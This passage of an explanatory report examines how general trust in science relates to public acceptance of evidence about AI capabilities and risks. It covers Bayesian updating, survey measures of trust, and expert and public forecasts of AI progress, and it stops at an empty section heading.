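# Trust in science and acceptance of evidence about AI capabilities and risks

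## What does it mean to reject evidence about AI, and why might trust in science matter?

Trust in science is people's confidence in scientists and scientific institutions as a whole. Social scientists have measured it for decades, largely because they expect it to affect what people believe about vaccines, the climate and other matters that few can check for themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of those matters. Companies and researchers publish evidence of what AI systems can do (capability evidence), such as test scores, demonstrations and checked proofs. They also publish evidence of harm from AI (risk evidence), such as incident reports, safety tests and expert forecasts. Some people reject both, perhaps because they distrust science in general, disagree with the particular conclusion, or wish it were false.

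Suppose a company reports that its new model can do a day's programming work without help. Ruth, Omar and Ines read the report, and none of them believes it.

Ruth thinks AI companies publish whatever suits them, so she would give no more weight to a report from the same company that the model had failed. This is institutional distrust, which means discounting a claim because of who makes it, whatever the claim says. Omar took his first programming job two years ago and does not want the claim to be true. He would have accepted a poor score without question, but because the score is good, he looks for flaws in the test. This is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, beyond what prior beliefs and the source's reliability justify. Ines manages a software team, thinks the company is honest and would be glad of the help. But she has given day-long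 tasks to similar tools and spent the next day repairing the results, so she suspects that the test tasks were tidier than real ones. She disagrees on the merits, which means she rejects the claim because of other beliefs or evidence, without any special distrust or wish for a particular answer.

A little probability shows how the three differ. A prior belief is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing the new evidence. Bayesian updating means changing that belief by the amount that the evidence and the source's reliability warrant under the rules of probability. If *r* is the probability that the source reports what is true, then in the simplest case

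odds after the report = odds before the report × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose Omar and Ruth both start at 30 percent, which is odds of 3 to 7. A reader who expects the company to be right nine times in ten multiplies those odds by 9 to get 27 to 7, or about 79 percent. Ruth gives the company only an even chance of reporting the truth, so she multiplies by 1 and stays at 30 percent. Her arithmetic is correct, and whether she is being reasonable depends on whether the company deserves so low a rating. Omar would rate the company at nine in ten on a neutral subject, so he ought to reach 79 percent, but he also stays at 30. Ines rates the company at nine in ten too, but she starts at 5 percent because of her experience. The report raises her estimate to about 32 percent, which is a large change even though she still doubts the claim.

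An interviewer who asked the three how likely the claim was would write down 30, 30 and 32 without learning why they gave those answers, which is much of what makes the subject difficult. Another difficulty is that rejecting evidence about AI is different from disliking AI. Someone can accept everything in the company's report and still want the model banned. Most surveys about AI measure attitudes of that sort, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people accept the evidence.

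### Why laypeople have to rely on trust

Ruth cannot run the test herself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) described a layperson who has not done the inquiry behind a claim, could not do it, cannot judge the merits of the expert's work, and may not understand it even when someone explains it to her. Hardwig argued that she can still believe the claim rationally, provided she has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. She would be worse off if she refused to depend on anyone, because she would be replacing tested beliefs with crude ones of her own. A chain of deference does have to end with a person who holds the evidence.

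Hardwig called this reliance blind, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman thought it didn't have to be. In *Experts* (2001), he argued that a layperson comparing two rival experts can see how well each one's arguments hold up against the other's objections. She can also find out how many other experts agree with each, what credentials and interests the two have, and how often they have been right before. Goldman also distinguished "esoteric" statements, which only experts can judge, from "exoteric" ones, which anybody can check, and noted that a statement can change from one kind to the other over time. For example, only astronomers in 2000 could assess a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day could check it.

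Trust matters while non-experts cannot yet check a claim themselves. Evidence about AI varies greatly in how easily they can check it, so "do people trust the evidence on AI?" is too broad a question.

### How much trust each kind of evidence needs

People need the least trust in science to accept evidence from their own use of a chatbot. Anyone who asks one to translate a letter into a language they read can judge the translation. But this evidence is limited, because someone who does not program may be unable to tell working code from code that only looks right, and one person's tasks are a small sample of what a system can do.

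Accepting a computer-checked proof takes only a little more trust, even when nobody can read the proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, more than any human could check, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But Alpöge had put it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, in which a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms. The next day the Lean community certified the proof as correct.

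Using the kernel to check an AI's proof isn't circular, because the kernel works nothing like an AI model. It applies fixed logical rules, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the checkers ran the kernel and also confirmed that all 175,187 files compile, that the theorem in the files is the one Riemann proposed, and that the proof uses no extra unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file byte for byte.

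Ruth would be right to notice that Alpöge announced the proof one day after Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing doesn't affect the mathematics, though, because the Lean kernel's check doesn't depend on the company's honesty. To reject the proof, she would have to distrust the Lean developers, Rubinstein and everyone else who ran the files. That would mean distrusting mathematicians as a group, which is much closer to general distrust of science than to suspicion of one firm. Lean can establish that the theorem is true but not who found the argument. For that, readers have the account of Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who says he steered the search and Claude far surpassed him in the last stages. The proof's value as evidence of Claude's capability therefore depends partly on his word.

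Accepting a company's test score takes a good deal more trust. The company picks the test, runs it and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can repeat the test if they have access to the model and the questions, but until someone does, readers are relying on the seller. In a parallel case from medicine, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An interest in the result can bias even a sincere judgment, and companies may also have paid for trials of the more promising drugs, so the gap does not show that anyone lied. Ruth therefore has a respectable reason to discount what a company reports about its own product, though she can't work out from these figures how large the discount should be for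 AI.

A reader who wants to correct for a company's interests does not know whether its risk report is more likely to understate or overstate the danger. Such a report may cover a model that outsiders cannot use, or incidents inside the company, and it often ends in a judgment call, for instance that some danger is "low". A reassuring conclusion helps the company sell its model, but an alarming one can also serve as advertising because it implies that the model is powerful.

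Accepting expert forecasts takes the most trust, because there is nothing yet to observe. Goldman thought track records might be the best way for laypeople to judge experts. They work well for forecasts that can be checked every few months, but badly for forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened. The number of experts who agree is also a limited guide. Using the same probability rule as above, Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have been just as likely to follow the first had the claim been false. This holds even if the second expert follows the first only 40 percent of the time. The second expert's agreement is evidence only if it is at least partly independent, and Goldman considered it extremely common for people in one field to take their views from a shared source.

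This order ranks evidence by how much trust it requires, not by its quality; a careful forecast can be better evidence than an afternoon with a chatbot. If general trust in science shapes what people believe about AI, its effect should be weak where they can see for themselves and stronger elsewhere. Company scores and risk reports are harder to place because accepting them depends partly on trust in a business.

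### Why AI is unlike vaccines or climate change

Scientists and doctors overwhelmingly recommend vaccines, so it is fairly clear that people who trust science should be more willing to accept them, and on the whole they are. Jason Gale, reporting for Bloomberg on a 2025 global survey, wrote that 36 percent of people who want a recommended vaccine immediately have a lot of trust in science, compared with 18 percent of those who do not get vaccines at all. The survey's publishers cautioned that other factors also shape vaccine decisions. Climate science also has one central message.

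Scientists offer both promises and warnings about AI, sometimes in the same interview. Experts also disagree about the largest risks, so deciding to trust scientists doesn't settle what to believe. Much of the evidence about AI comes from the companies that sell it. Drug companies also test their own products, but public regulators review the results before a vaccine reaches patients, whereas an AI company can publish a test score without such a review.

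Trust in science could make people more worried about AI or less worried. One person with high trust hears warnings about AI and grows more worried. Another has the same trust but grows less worried, because they are also a technological optimist, someone who believes that science and technology solve more problems than they create. A survey that averaged the two might find no link between trust and worry, even though trust had influenced both people.

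People also differ in what they want to be true. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication, told Pearson (2026), in *The Surprising Truth About Trust in Science*, that people often object to the policies that follow from a finding more than to the finding itself. Someone who opposes regulation on principle, for example, will find it easy to dislike science that could lead to it. The same evidence about AI can suggest that one reader's job is at risk, raise the value of another's shares and strengthen a third's case for new laws.

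### How much people trust science now

The largest survey of trust in science is the Wellcome Global Monitor, which Wellcome, a health research foundation in London, published in 2018, 2020 and 2026. For the 2026 edition, interviewers questioned more than 140,000 people in 140 countries during 2025. Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind* (2026) reports that across the 108 countries present in all three rounds, 72 percent of people expressed at least some trust in science in 2025, down from 80 percent in 2020 and 77 percent in 2018. The share with little or no trust rose from 13 to 19 percent. Among people living comfortably, 39 percent trusted science "a lot", compared with 20 percent of those struggling financially.

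Pew Research Center reported in January 2026 that 77 percent of U.S. adults had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists serve the public interest, including 28 percent who had a great deal. The total was about the same as a year earlier and ten points lower than in April 2020. It was 90 percent among Democrats and 65 percent among Republicans, a gap that has been broadly similar in every Pew survey since 2021.

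The two headline figures are similar, but Wellcome's is about trust in science and Pew's is about whether scientists act in the public interest. RAND's *Examining public trust in science* criticizes much of the research for failing to separate trust in scientists, in institutions and in the scientific system, and for rarely examining outright distrust directly. In the Wellcome survey, 81 percent of people said that scientific work benefits people like them, but only 36 percent thought it benefits most people in their country. Carmelo Polino, who has worked on science surveys across Latin America, warned against mistaking such reservations for a rejection of science, because people can accept its authority and still question how its benefits are shared. This matters for AI because someone with this view might believe every claim about its capabilities and still expect the gains to go to others.

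If fewer than a quarter of American adults lack confidence in scientists, general distrust alone can hardly explain why half the country would doubt a claim about AI, unless many of those with "a fair amount" of confidence are more suspicious than the phrase suggests. Wellcome's 2026 questionnaire covered AI for the first time, as Noticias reported in *La confianza en la ciencia se mantiene en niveles similares* (2026), so the same respondents were asked about both general trust and AI.

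Even then, a correlation between distrust of science and rejection of AI evidence would settle little, because people who distrust scientists may also hold different prior beliefs about what machines can do, or have more to lose if the machines work. The central question is whether general distrust of science still predicts rejection of AI evidence after accounting for disagreement with the specific conclusion. Answering it requires finding people who started at the same 30 percent as Omar and Ruth, have the same stake in the outcome, and differ only in how much they trust scientists, then testing whether the same report changes their beliefs by different amounts.

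## How do surveys measure trust in science and acceptance of AI evidence?

To compare people who differ only in their trust, a researcher needs to measure how much each person trusts scientists and how far each person accepts a piece of evidence. Social scientists have studied trust for decades and have several scales for it, but they have done much less work on acceptance. The choice of question matters because two sensible questions about trust can put the same person at opposite ends of the scale.

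### One question about confidence

Surveys most commonly measure trust in science with a single question. In October 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) asked U.S. adults how much confidence they had in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". Half of the sample, 2,565 people, were asked about scientists, along with groups such as elected officials and the military. Of these, 77 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists, 19 percent had not too much, and 3 percent had none at all.

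Other organizations word the question differently, and the political scientist Ben Seyd (2025) lists three common versions in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, includes a question about confidence in "the scientific community". The European Social Survey has one about how much people trust scientists, and the polling company Ipsos asks how much people trust scientists to tell the truth.

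These wordings measure different things. Ruth's arithmetic differed from a trusting reader's in *r*, the probability that the source reports what is true. That probability depends on whether the people behind the report know the answer and pass it on honestly. The Ipsos wording covers honesty. Pew's covers goodwill, and a person can believe that scientists mean well and still think they get a lot wrong.

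Results also depend on how analysts combine the answers and whether the survey offers a middle answer. The share of Americans who told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists was 76 percent in 2016 and 77 percent in 2025, but the share with a *great deal* of confidence rose from 21 to 28 percent. Pew offers no middle answer, so respondents have to lean one way or the other. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, according to Seyd, an average of 56 percent of people trusted scientists and 15 percent distrusted them, leaving 29 percent who did neither.

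Seyd objects that questions like these measure how much trust people have but give little information about distrust. RAND also distinguishes a lack of trust, which may be passive and reflect little interest in the subject, from distrust, which involves a belief that scientists may mislead people or act in bad faith. Under the probability rule, a person with no opinion of a source might give it an even chance of being right, as Ruth did, and stay at 30 percent. A person who thinks the source is right only three times in ten multiplies their odds by 3/7, so the report lowers their belief in the claim from 30 percent to about 16. Both people could choose "not too much confidence" on a survey.

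### Twelve questions, or thirteen

Seyd's other objection is that trust has several parts, which one question cannot cover. Cologna and colleagues (2025) asked twelve questions in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Their 71,922 respondents described most scientists on five-point scales, such as from very dishonest to very honest. Three questions are about competence (how expert, intelligent and qualified scientists are), three about integrity (how honest, ethical and sincere they are), three about benevolence (such as whether they care about people's wellbeing) and three about openness (such as whether they welcome feedback). A respondent's score is the mean of the twelve answers.

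The average trust score was 3.62 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.70. People rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, followed by integrity at 3.58, benevolence at 3.55 and openness at 3.33. While 78 percent thought scientists were well qualified to do research, only 57 percent thought most of them were honest. A single question about confidence would not distinguish someone who doubts a safety report because its writers seem unqualified from someone who thinks they are hiding something, and the two need different answers.

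Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists rather than science because the word "science" may bring to mind institutions, methods or individual people. They told respondents at the start that scientists are people who study nature, medicine, physics, economics, history and psychology, among other things. Computer science and engineering are not on that list, so many people may have answered without thinking of AI researchers.

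Asking more questions also reduces noise. Researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, a number that normally falls between 0 and 1. If *k* questions correlate with one another at an average of *c*, then

alpha = *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

*Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025), which presents the full dataset, reports an alpha of 0.93 for the twelve questions. That implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between pairs of questions, which is also roughly the reliability of asking only one of them.

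Measurement noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose trust and worry about AI truly correlate at 0.30, and a survey measures worry with a reliability of 0.87. A survey with all twelve trust questions should find a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.93 × 0.87), or about 0.27, while a survey with one trust question should find about 0.20. A single-question survey that finds a weak link between trust and attitudes to AI may therefore be underestimating a moderate one. High reliability doesn't prove that the questions measure the right thing, though. Mede and colleagues suspect that a few of the twelve are redundant in some countries, including the United States.

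Their survey also included a question very similar to Pew's. Answers to it had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on the scale, so the two measures share about half their variation. Some of the other half is noise, and some probably comes from people who think scientists are competent but don't care about the public, or the reverse. The scale correlated less strongly (0.47) with agreement that scientific methods are the best way to find out what is true. Someone who trusts scientific methods more than scientists might accept a computer-checked proof but doubt an expert forecast.

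Trust scores are harder to compare between countries than within one. Average scores ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt. Mede and colleagues found that the same general structure of trust fitted the answers in every country, but they could not assume that people with equal trust in different countries would give equal answers. Part of the gap between Albania and Egypt may therefore come from differences in how people use the scale.

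The questionnaire also included two statements closer to outright distrust, that scientists are only interested in their own advantage and that they are "in cahoots with politicians and businesses". Agreement with these correlated at only −0.34 with the twelve-question trust score. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, which weakens the correlation, but the figure still suggests that distrust is more than low trust.

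None of the twelve questions mentions money or independence. That is a problem for research on AI, where so much of the evidence comes from companies. *Public Trust in Science* (Coringrato, Besse and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent research from Europe, the United States and Canada for RAND Europe. The project's five qualities of trustworthy science (expertise, integrity, benevolence, transparency and responsiveness) are close to Cologna's four, with openness split into transparency and responsiveness. But the RAND team found that people responding to scientists on social media often talked about funding, governance and commercial ties. In *Public Trust in Science and Scientific Trustworthiness* (2026), Wellcome, the health foundation that paid for the work, describes the research as fragmented.

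Questions about bias and careerism do appear in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) survey questions*. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, uses thirteen questions in five groups:

- *Credible*: scientists are competent, are trustworthy and share my values.
- *Prudent*: scientists feel superior to others, science creates new problems, and scientists cut corners to get grants and publish. Agreeing with these lowers the score.
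- *Unbiased*: scientists give the public unbiased conclusions and can overcome their human and political biases.
- *Self-correcting*: scientists act against fraud, catch mistakes through peer review and take responsibility for errors.
- *Beneficial*: U.S. scientists' findings in the past decade have benefited the country and people like me.

Answers vary widely between questions about trust in scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024), 70 percent of 1,547 adults agreed that scientists are competent and 59 percent that they are trustworthy, but 45 percent thought scientists' conclusions were unbiased and 36 percent thought scientists shared their values. Forty percent agreed that scientists cut corners. Averaging all thirteen answers would hide most of this variation, and for AI the questions on bias would probably be most useful to look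 at separately.

### When a trust question measures optimism

Three of the thirteen FASS questions, the one on new problems and the two on benefits, are about the effects of science on the world, so the answers are weak evidence of whether a person believes what scientists report. Seyd suggests calling such judgments "support for science". In this report's terms, they are closer to technological optimism. Two measures that researchers have used in AI surveys depend on these judgments much more heavily than FASS does.

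*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,519 American adults into low, moderate and high groups using an index of the "cultural authority of science". The University of Wisconsin–Madison team built the index from three measures: trust in science as a way of producing reliable knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Each is reasonable to measure, but combining them makes results about AI hard to interpret.

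Suppose, for simplicity, that the three parts of the index have equal weight and are uncorrelated with one another. Suppose also that optimism about science correlates at 0.40 with expecting benefits from AI, while trust in scientific knowledge and deference to scientists don't correlate with it at all. The index would still correlate with expected benefits at 0.40/√3, or about 0.23, which a reader could easily mistake for an effect of trust. With risk, a reader could miss a real effect of trust, because optimism and trust in scientists' warnings may cancel out. In the actual data, people high on the index were twice as likely as those low on it to expect large benefits from AI, but the two groups differed little on risk. The published tables don't show which part of the index was responsible.

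The other measure is a single question from Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). They asked 1,330 American adults to place themselves on a seven-point scale between the view that science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" and the view that it "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". They counted answers nearer the first view as higher "trust in science".

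Neither end of that scale refers to scientists, honesty or accuracy. Someone who believes what climate scientists say about fossil fuels has good reason to think that science creates new problems. Palm and colleagues openly describe their measure as trust in the *effects* of science on society, and they call it optimism when reporting their results. But they keep the label "trust in science" in their hypotheses and tables, so a reader who sees only the headline finding, that people with more trust worried less about AI, will probably think it is about believing scientists.

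The Annenberg figures suggest that Palm's question could misclassify many people who trust scientists. Its pessimistic option uses the same words as the FASS statement that science replaces old problems with new ones, and only 23 percent of Annenberg respondents disagreed with that statement. Since 59 percent of the same respondents called scientists trustworthy, at least 36 percent must have trusted scientists without disagreeing with the statement. Many of them would presumably choose the middle or the pessimistic half of Palm's scale, and so count as having moderate or low trust.

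Pew asks separately about confidence in scientists and about whether science has had a mostly positive effect on society. In October 2025, 61 percent said the effect was mostly positive, 16 points fewer than had confidence in scientists.

### What counts as accepting evidence

AI surveys mostly measure how people feel about AI. Palm and colleagues asked how concerned people were about eight possible outcomes and averaged the answers, with an alpha of 0.87. The outcomes included familiar ones, such as fake audio in an election or scam calls, and a less familiar one in which robots that look like furry kittens teach kindergarten children to read. A respondent could be extremely worried by the idea of these robots and still be sure they will never exist.

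Worry depends on how likely a harm seems and how bad it would be. One person might think a harm 60 percent likely but rate its badness at only 2 out of 10, while another might think it 15 percent likely and rate its badness at 8. If worry is roughly likelihood times badness, both score 1.2 and give an interviewer the same answer, even though they disagree widely about likelihood, which is what risk evidence such as a safety test mainly bears on. Worry can also depend on things other than whether a person accepts the evidence. Someone who accepts it may be calm because she is retired or expects regulators to deal with the problem, and someone who rejects it may have been worried since long before the test.

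Questions about perceived risk and benefit have the same weakness. Eom and colleagues asked how risky, and how beneficial, AI would be for society, for the average American and for the respondent. On risk to society, 48.6 percent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 24.1 percent on risk to themselves, so a researcher could use the same survey to describe Americans as alarmed or as relaxed. The top two answers are "mostly" and "very" risky in one published table but "very" and "extremely" risky in another.

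Palm and colleagues also asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or the reverse. Someone who accepts all the evidence on both sides may choose the middle of this scale, and so may someone who thinks AI is mostly hype and will do little good or harm.

Support for AI is an even less direct measure of whether people accept evidence, because it is a view about what people ought to do. It also depends on who pays. In Eom's survey, 61 percent supported research that involves AI, but only 47 percent supported federal funding for it.

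Questions about what AI can do, or will do, come closer to measuring acceptance of AI evidence. Eom and colleagues asked people whether generative AI systems can produce reliable content, and 49 percent at least somewhat agreed. Only 26 percent agreed that the systems can distinguish true from false. Evidence about AI capabilities bears directly on these claims, although "reliable" is vague enough that two people with the same belief could answer differently. Some of the questions about hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact, have definite answers. For example, 68 percent correctly rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. But 53 percent had seen an AI give them a wrong answer that sounded right, so many people may have learned this from experience, without having to trust scientists.

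A belief measured once also leaves out where the person started. Ruth, Omar and Ines ended at 30, 30 and 32 percent, and only Ines had moved. A researcher who asks for the probability before and after showing people a report can recover the weight each of them gave it:

weight = odds after / odds before

The weight is about 9 for Ines and 1 for Ruth and Omar, where 1 means they gave the report no weight. The number describes how each person responded to the evidence, but explaining why Ruth and Omar responded as they did takes further work.

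Researchers can also show people a particular study and ask how credible or well conducted it is. This is the most direct question because it is about the evidence itself, but one rating can combine opinions of the source and the method with feelings about the result. Ines might call the company's test competent and still doubt that its results apply much to her own work. Omar might call it shoddy because he dislikes what it found.

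### One respondent, six results

Lena, an invented hospital pharmacist, shows how much these choices matter. She thinks researchers are competent and mostly honest. She has also seen bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic after another, a problem she learned about from scientists, and has concluded that science tends to replace old problems with new ones.

Lena answers mostly 4 and 5 on the twelve-question scale and scores 4.17, about 0.8 standard deviations above the average in Cologna's survey. Suppose that on an index like Eom's she gets 5 out of 5 for trust in scientific knowledge, 3 for deference and 1 for optimism. Her average of 3 puts her in the moderate group. On Palm's question she chooses 6 out of 7, towards "creates new problems". The analysts reverse the scale so that high numbers mean trust, which makes her score 2, well below the midpoint of 4.

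Lena's attitude toward AI and her acceptance of evidence about it are separate outcomes. She rates how beneficial AI will be for society at 2 out of 5, below the average of 3 in Eom's survey. She also reads a university study in which a chatbot got one in five questions about drug doses wrong. Before reading it, she thought it 40 percent likely that the chatbot made errors that often. She expects such researchers to be right nine times in ten, so she moves to 86 percent. She accepts the evidence more fully than a typical reader, who expects them to be right seven times in ten and moves from 40 to 61 percent.

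A correlation is an average, over everyone in the sample, of how far each person is from the mean on one measure multiplied by how far they are on the other. Lena pushes it up when she is on the same side of the mean for both, and down when she is on opposite sides. If 4 is the mean on Palm's question, her six contributions are these:

| How the researcher measures trust | Expects AI to benefit society (Lena is below average) | Accepts the drug-dose study (Lena is above average) |
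|---|---|---|
| Twelve-question scale (above average) | Negative | Positive |
| Cultural authority index (average) | None | None |
| Palm's question (below average) | Positive | Negative |

In a sample with many people like her, a researcher using the twelve-question scale would find that people who trust science expect less good from AI and are more willing to accept the study. Using Palm's question with the same people would give the opposite result on both counts. Most samples also include people who trust scientists and love new technology, or who dislike both, and for them the two measures agree. The sign of a published result therefore depends partly on the mix of respondents, which nobody can work out from a single trust question.

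### Who answers, and what they have just read

Pew and the Annenberg center use probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. Pew has given tablets and data plans to people without home internet. Palm and colleagues used a panel called Forthright, whose members volunteer, and matched their respondents to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Eom and colleagues also used Forthright, so two of the main American studies linking science attitudes to AI drew their respondents from the same volunteer panel.

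Matching a sample to the census corrects for having too few older people, but not for having too few people who distrust researchers, because the census does not measure trust. Such people are probably less willing to join a survey panel. Their absence would raise the average level of trust in the sample. If almost everybody in a sample trusts scientists at least moderately, researchers also have little chance of seeing the effects of strong distrust.

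Probability samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. The 3 percent of Pew's half-sample with no confidence in scientists come to about 77 people. A group that size has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, even before accounting for weighting. The Annenberg survey of February 2024 had 1,555 respondents, but weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 820, which gives the published margin of 3.4 points. Half of the respondents answered the questions about scientists working on AI, and the margin for that half is nearly 5 points.

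Cologna and colleagues set quotas for each age group and gender and filled them mostly from commercial online panels. Of roughly 167,000 people who began the questionnaire, about 95,000 did not finish it because they gave up, their quota was full or they failed an attention check. Younger and less educated people failed the checks more often. In several countries, including India, Ethiopia and Ghana, the survey was in English only, so it reached the better educated. Across the whole sample, 59 percent of people had been to university or its equivalent. Weighting reduced their share to 28 percent, but it assumes that the few less educated people who took part think like those who did not.

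Question order can bias a survey as much as the choice of sample, particularly when questions about trust follow questions about AI. After answering eight questions about dangerous machines, a person may picture an AI engineer when the interviewer mentions scientists. Their answer will then describe trust in that field, but the researcher will record it as trust in science generally. People also like to seem consistent, so they may adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. Either effect would create or strengthen a link between trust and attitudes to AI in the results.

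Palm and colleagues began their survey by defining AI for everyone as the ability of computers "to learn and act like humans", so respondents had AI in mind before they reached any question about science. Eom and colleagues gave a longer description, in which AI can "replace humans for many tasks", and that phrase may have worried some people. Cologna's survey was not about AI, but its respondents also answered questions about the benefits of science and its role in military technology before they rated scientists.

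The Annenberg researchers avoided asking anyone to rate AI scientists and scientists in general on the thirteen questions in the same interview. In November 2023 they asked half of their panel about scientists in general and the other half about climate scientists. Eleven weeks later they asked the first half about scientists working on AI and the second half about scientists in general. The share who called scientists in general trustworthy fell from 63 percent in November to 55 percent in February, which is more than the margin of error would explain. Because different people answered each time, the drop could be a real change of opinion, a difference between the two halves or a lingering effect of the questions about climate scientists.

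A simpler remedy would be to ask everything in one interview, with a random half of the sample answering the trust questions first and the rest answering the AI questions first. If the link between trust and AI attitudes were stronger among those asked about AI first, the difference would directly measure how much question order had contributed to it.

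## What do people doubt about AI, and what reasons do they give?

The public expects AI to advance more slowly than specialists expect, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people reject expert evidence. Very few people think AI is harmless, and when researchers asked a group of doubters for their reasons, the answers were mostly about AI itself rather than the people making the claims. Specialists share many of these doubts.

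### What the public expects AI to do

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) the same questions. Some of the questions use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times human programmers on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, at which it succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time. This measure is the nearest real equivalent to the report that Ruth, Omar and Ines refused to believe, although METR does not sell models.

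The first, second and fourth rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers panelists gave between April 20 and May 11. The third comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey that ended on June 10. In that row, a major harm event is one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The first three rows give medians.

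| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 62 percent | 70 percent | 35 percent |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the U.S. over 20 years | 57.5 percent | 69.8 percent | 42 percent |

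When the first of these surveys opened, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to what the experts and superforecasters expected by then.

All three groups had expected progress to slow down. METR's horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Getting from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so at that pace a model would have reached eight hours around late October 2026. The median expert answers to the two questions imply one doubling about every three years, and the public's median answers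 imply one every eight years. Medians from separate questions may not describe any real person's view, but both rates are so much slower than the recent one that this matters little.

Later evidence suggests that the slowdown has not arrived. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks and some that need more judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same day by the writer Ramez Naam, compared METR-style estimates with records of real work inside AI companies. Naam's figures imply a horizon of nearly nine hours at 80 percent success for OpenAI's models. The estimate is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability that normally tracks METR's results, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement. If it is right, AI did in 2026 what the median expert expected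 by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

Americans also tend to rate AI below people on specific tasks. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, respondents still considered AI worse than people at every task that was also in the 2023 survey. But the share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was toward "about the same". Homework help was the only task on which the share who said AI was better than a person rose, from 26 to 29 percent.

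### Few people think AI is harmless

Americans' opinion of AI's effects worsened while their opinion of its abilities improved. Gallup found that 39 percent thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. Fifty-two percent said it does equal amounts of both, and 9 percent said it does more good. Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm rose from 36 to 47 percent in one year. A researcher who treated dislike of AI as rejection of evidence about its capabilities would therefore have wrongly concluded that Americans were becoming more doubtful of its abilities.

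People who see no risk in AI would most naturally say it does more good than harm. The 9 percent who gave that answer are a rough upper limit on the share who see no risk, since many of them probably think AI does some harm. The limit is rough because someone who thinks AI has hardly any effect might say the harm and good are equal. Even so, a theory of why people reject risk evidence outright would apply to a small group.

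In the table above, the public was gloomier than the experts about AI's overall effect, yet thought a major disaster about half as likely. Doubt about AI's capabilities may explain both views. Experts most often expected such disasters to come from cyberattacks and from AI errors in power grids and other critical systems. A person who thinks AI will stay fairly weak has less reason to expect either kind of disaster. But even fairly weak AI could displace workers or make people worse at forming relationships, which 67 percent of the public expected it to do.

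A few people doubt both the promises and the dangers. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes from a random sample in the summer and autumn of 2024 and grouped them by their answers on five possible effects of AI. About 47 percent were optimists, who mostly expected benefits. Another 42 percent were ambivalent, and most of them expected medical breakthroughs but also mass unemployment and damage to democracy. The remaining 11 percent were skeptics. None of them thought AI would raise living standards, a third expected medical breakthroughs, and only 8 percent expected mass unemployment.

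Some of the Swedish answers are hard to treat as forecasts. Only 28 percent thought AI would lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as a human, but 34 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Perhaps some respondents thought a superintelligent machine could still be unable to do some manual jobs. More likely, many judged each scenario by how plausible it sounded, without comparing it with the others. If so, part of the gap between the public and the experts comes from answers that people had not thought about much, and those answers may not reflect settled beliefs that distrust could explain.

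### The reasons people give

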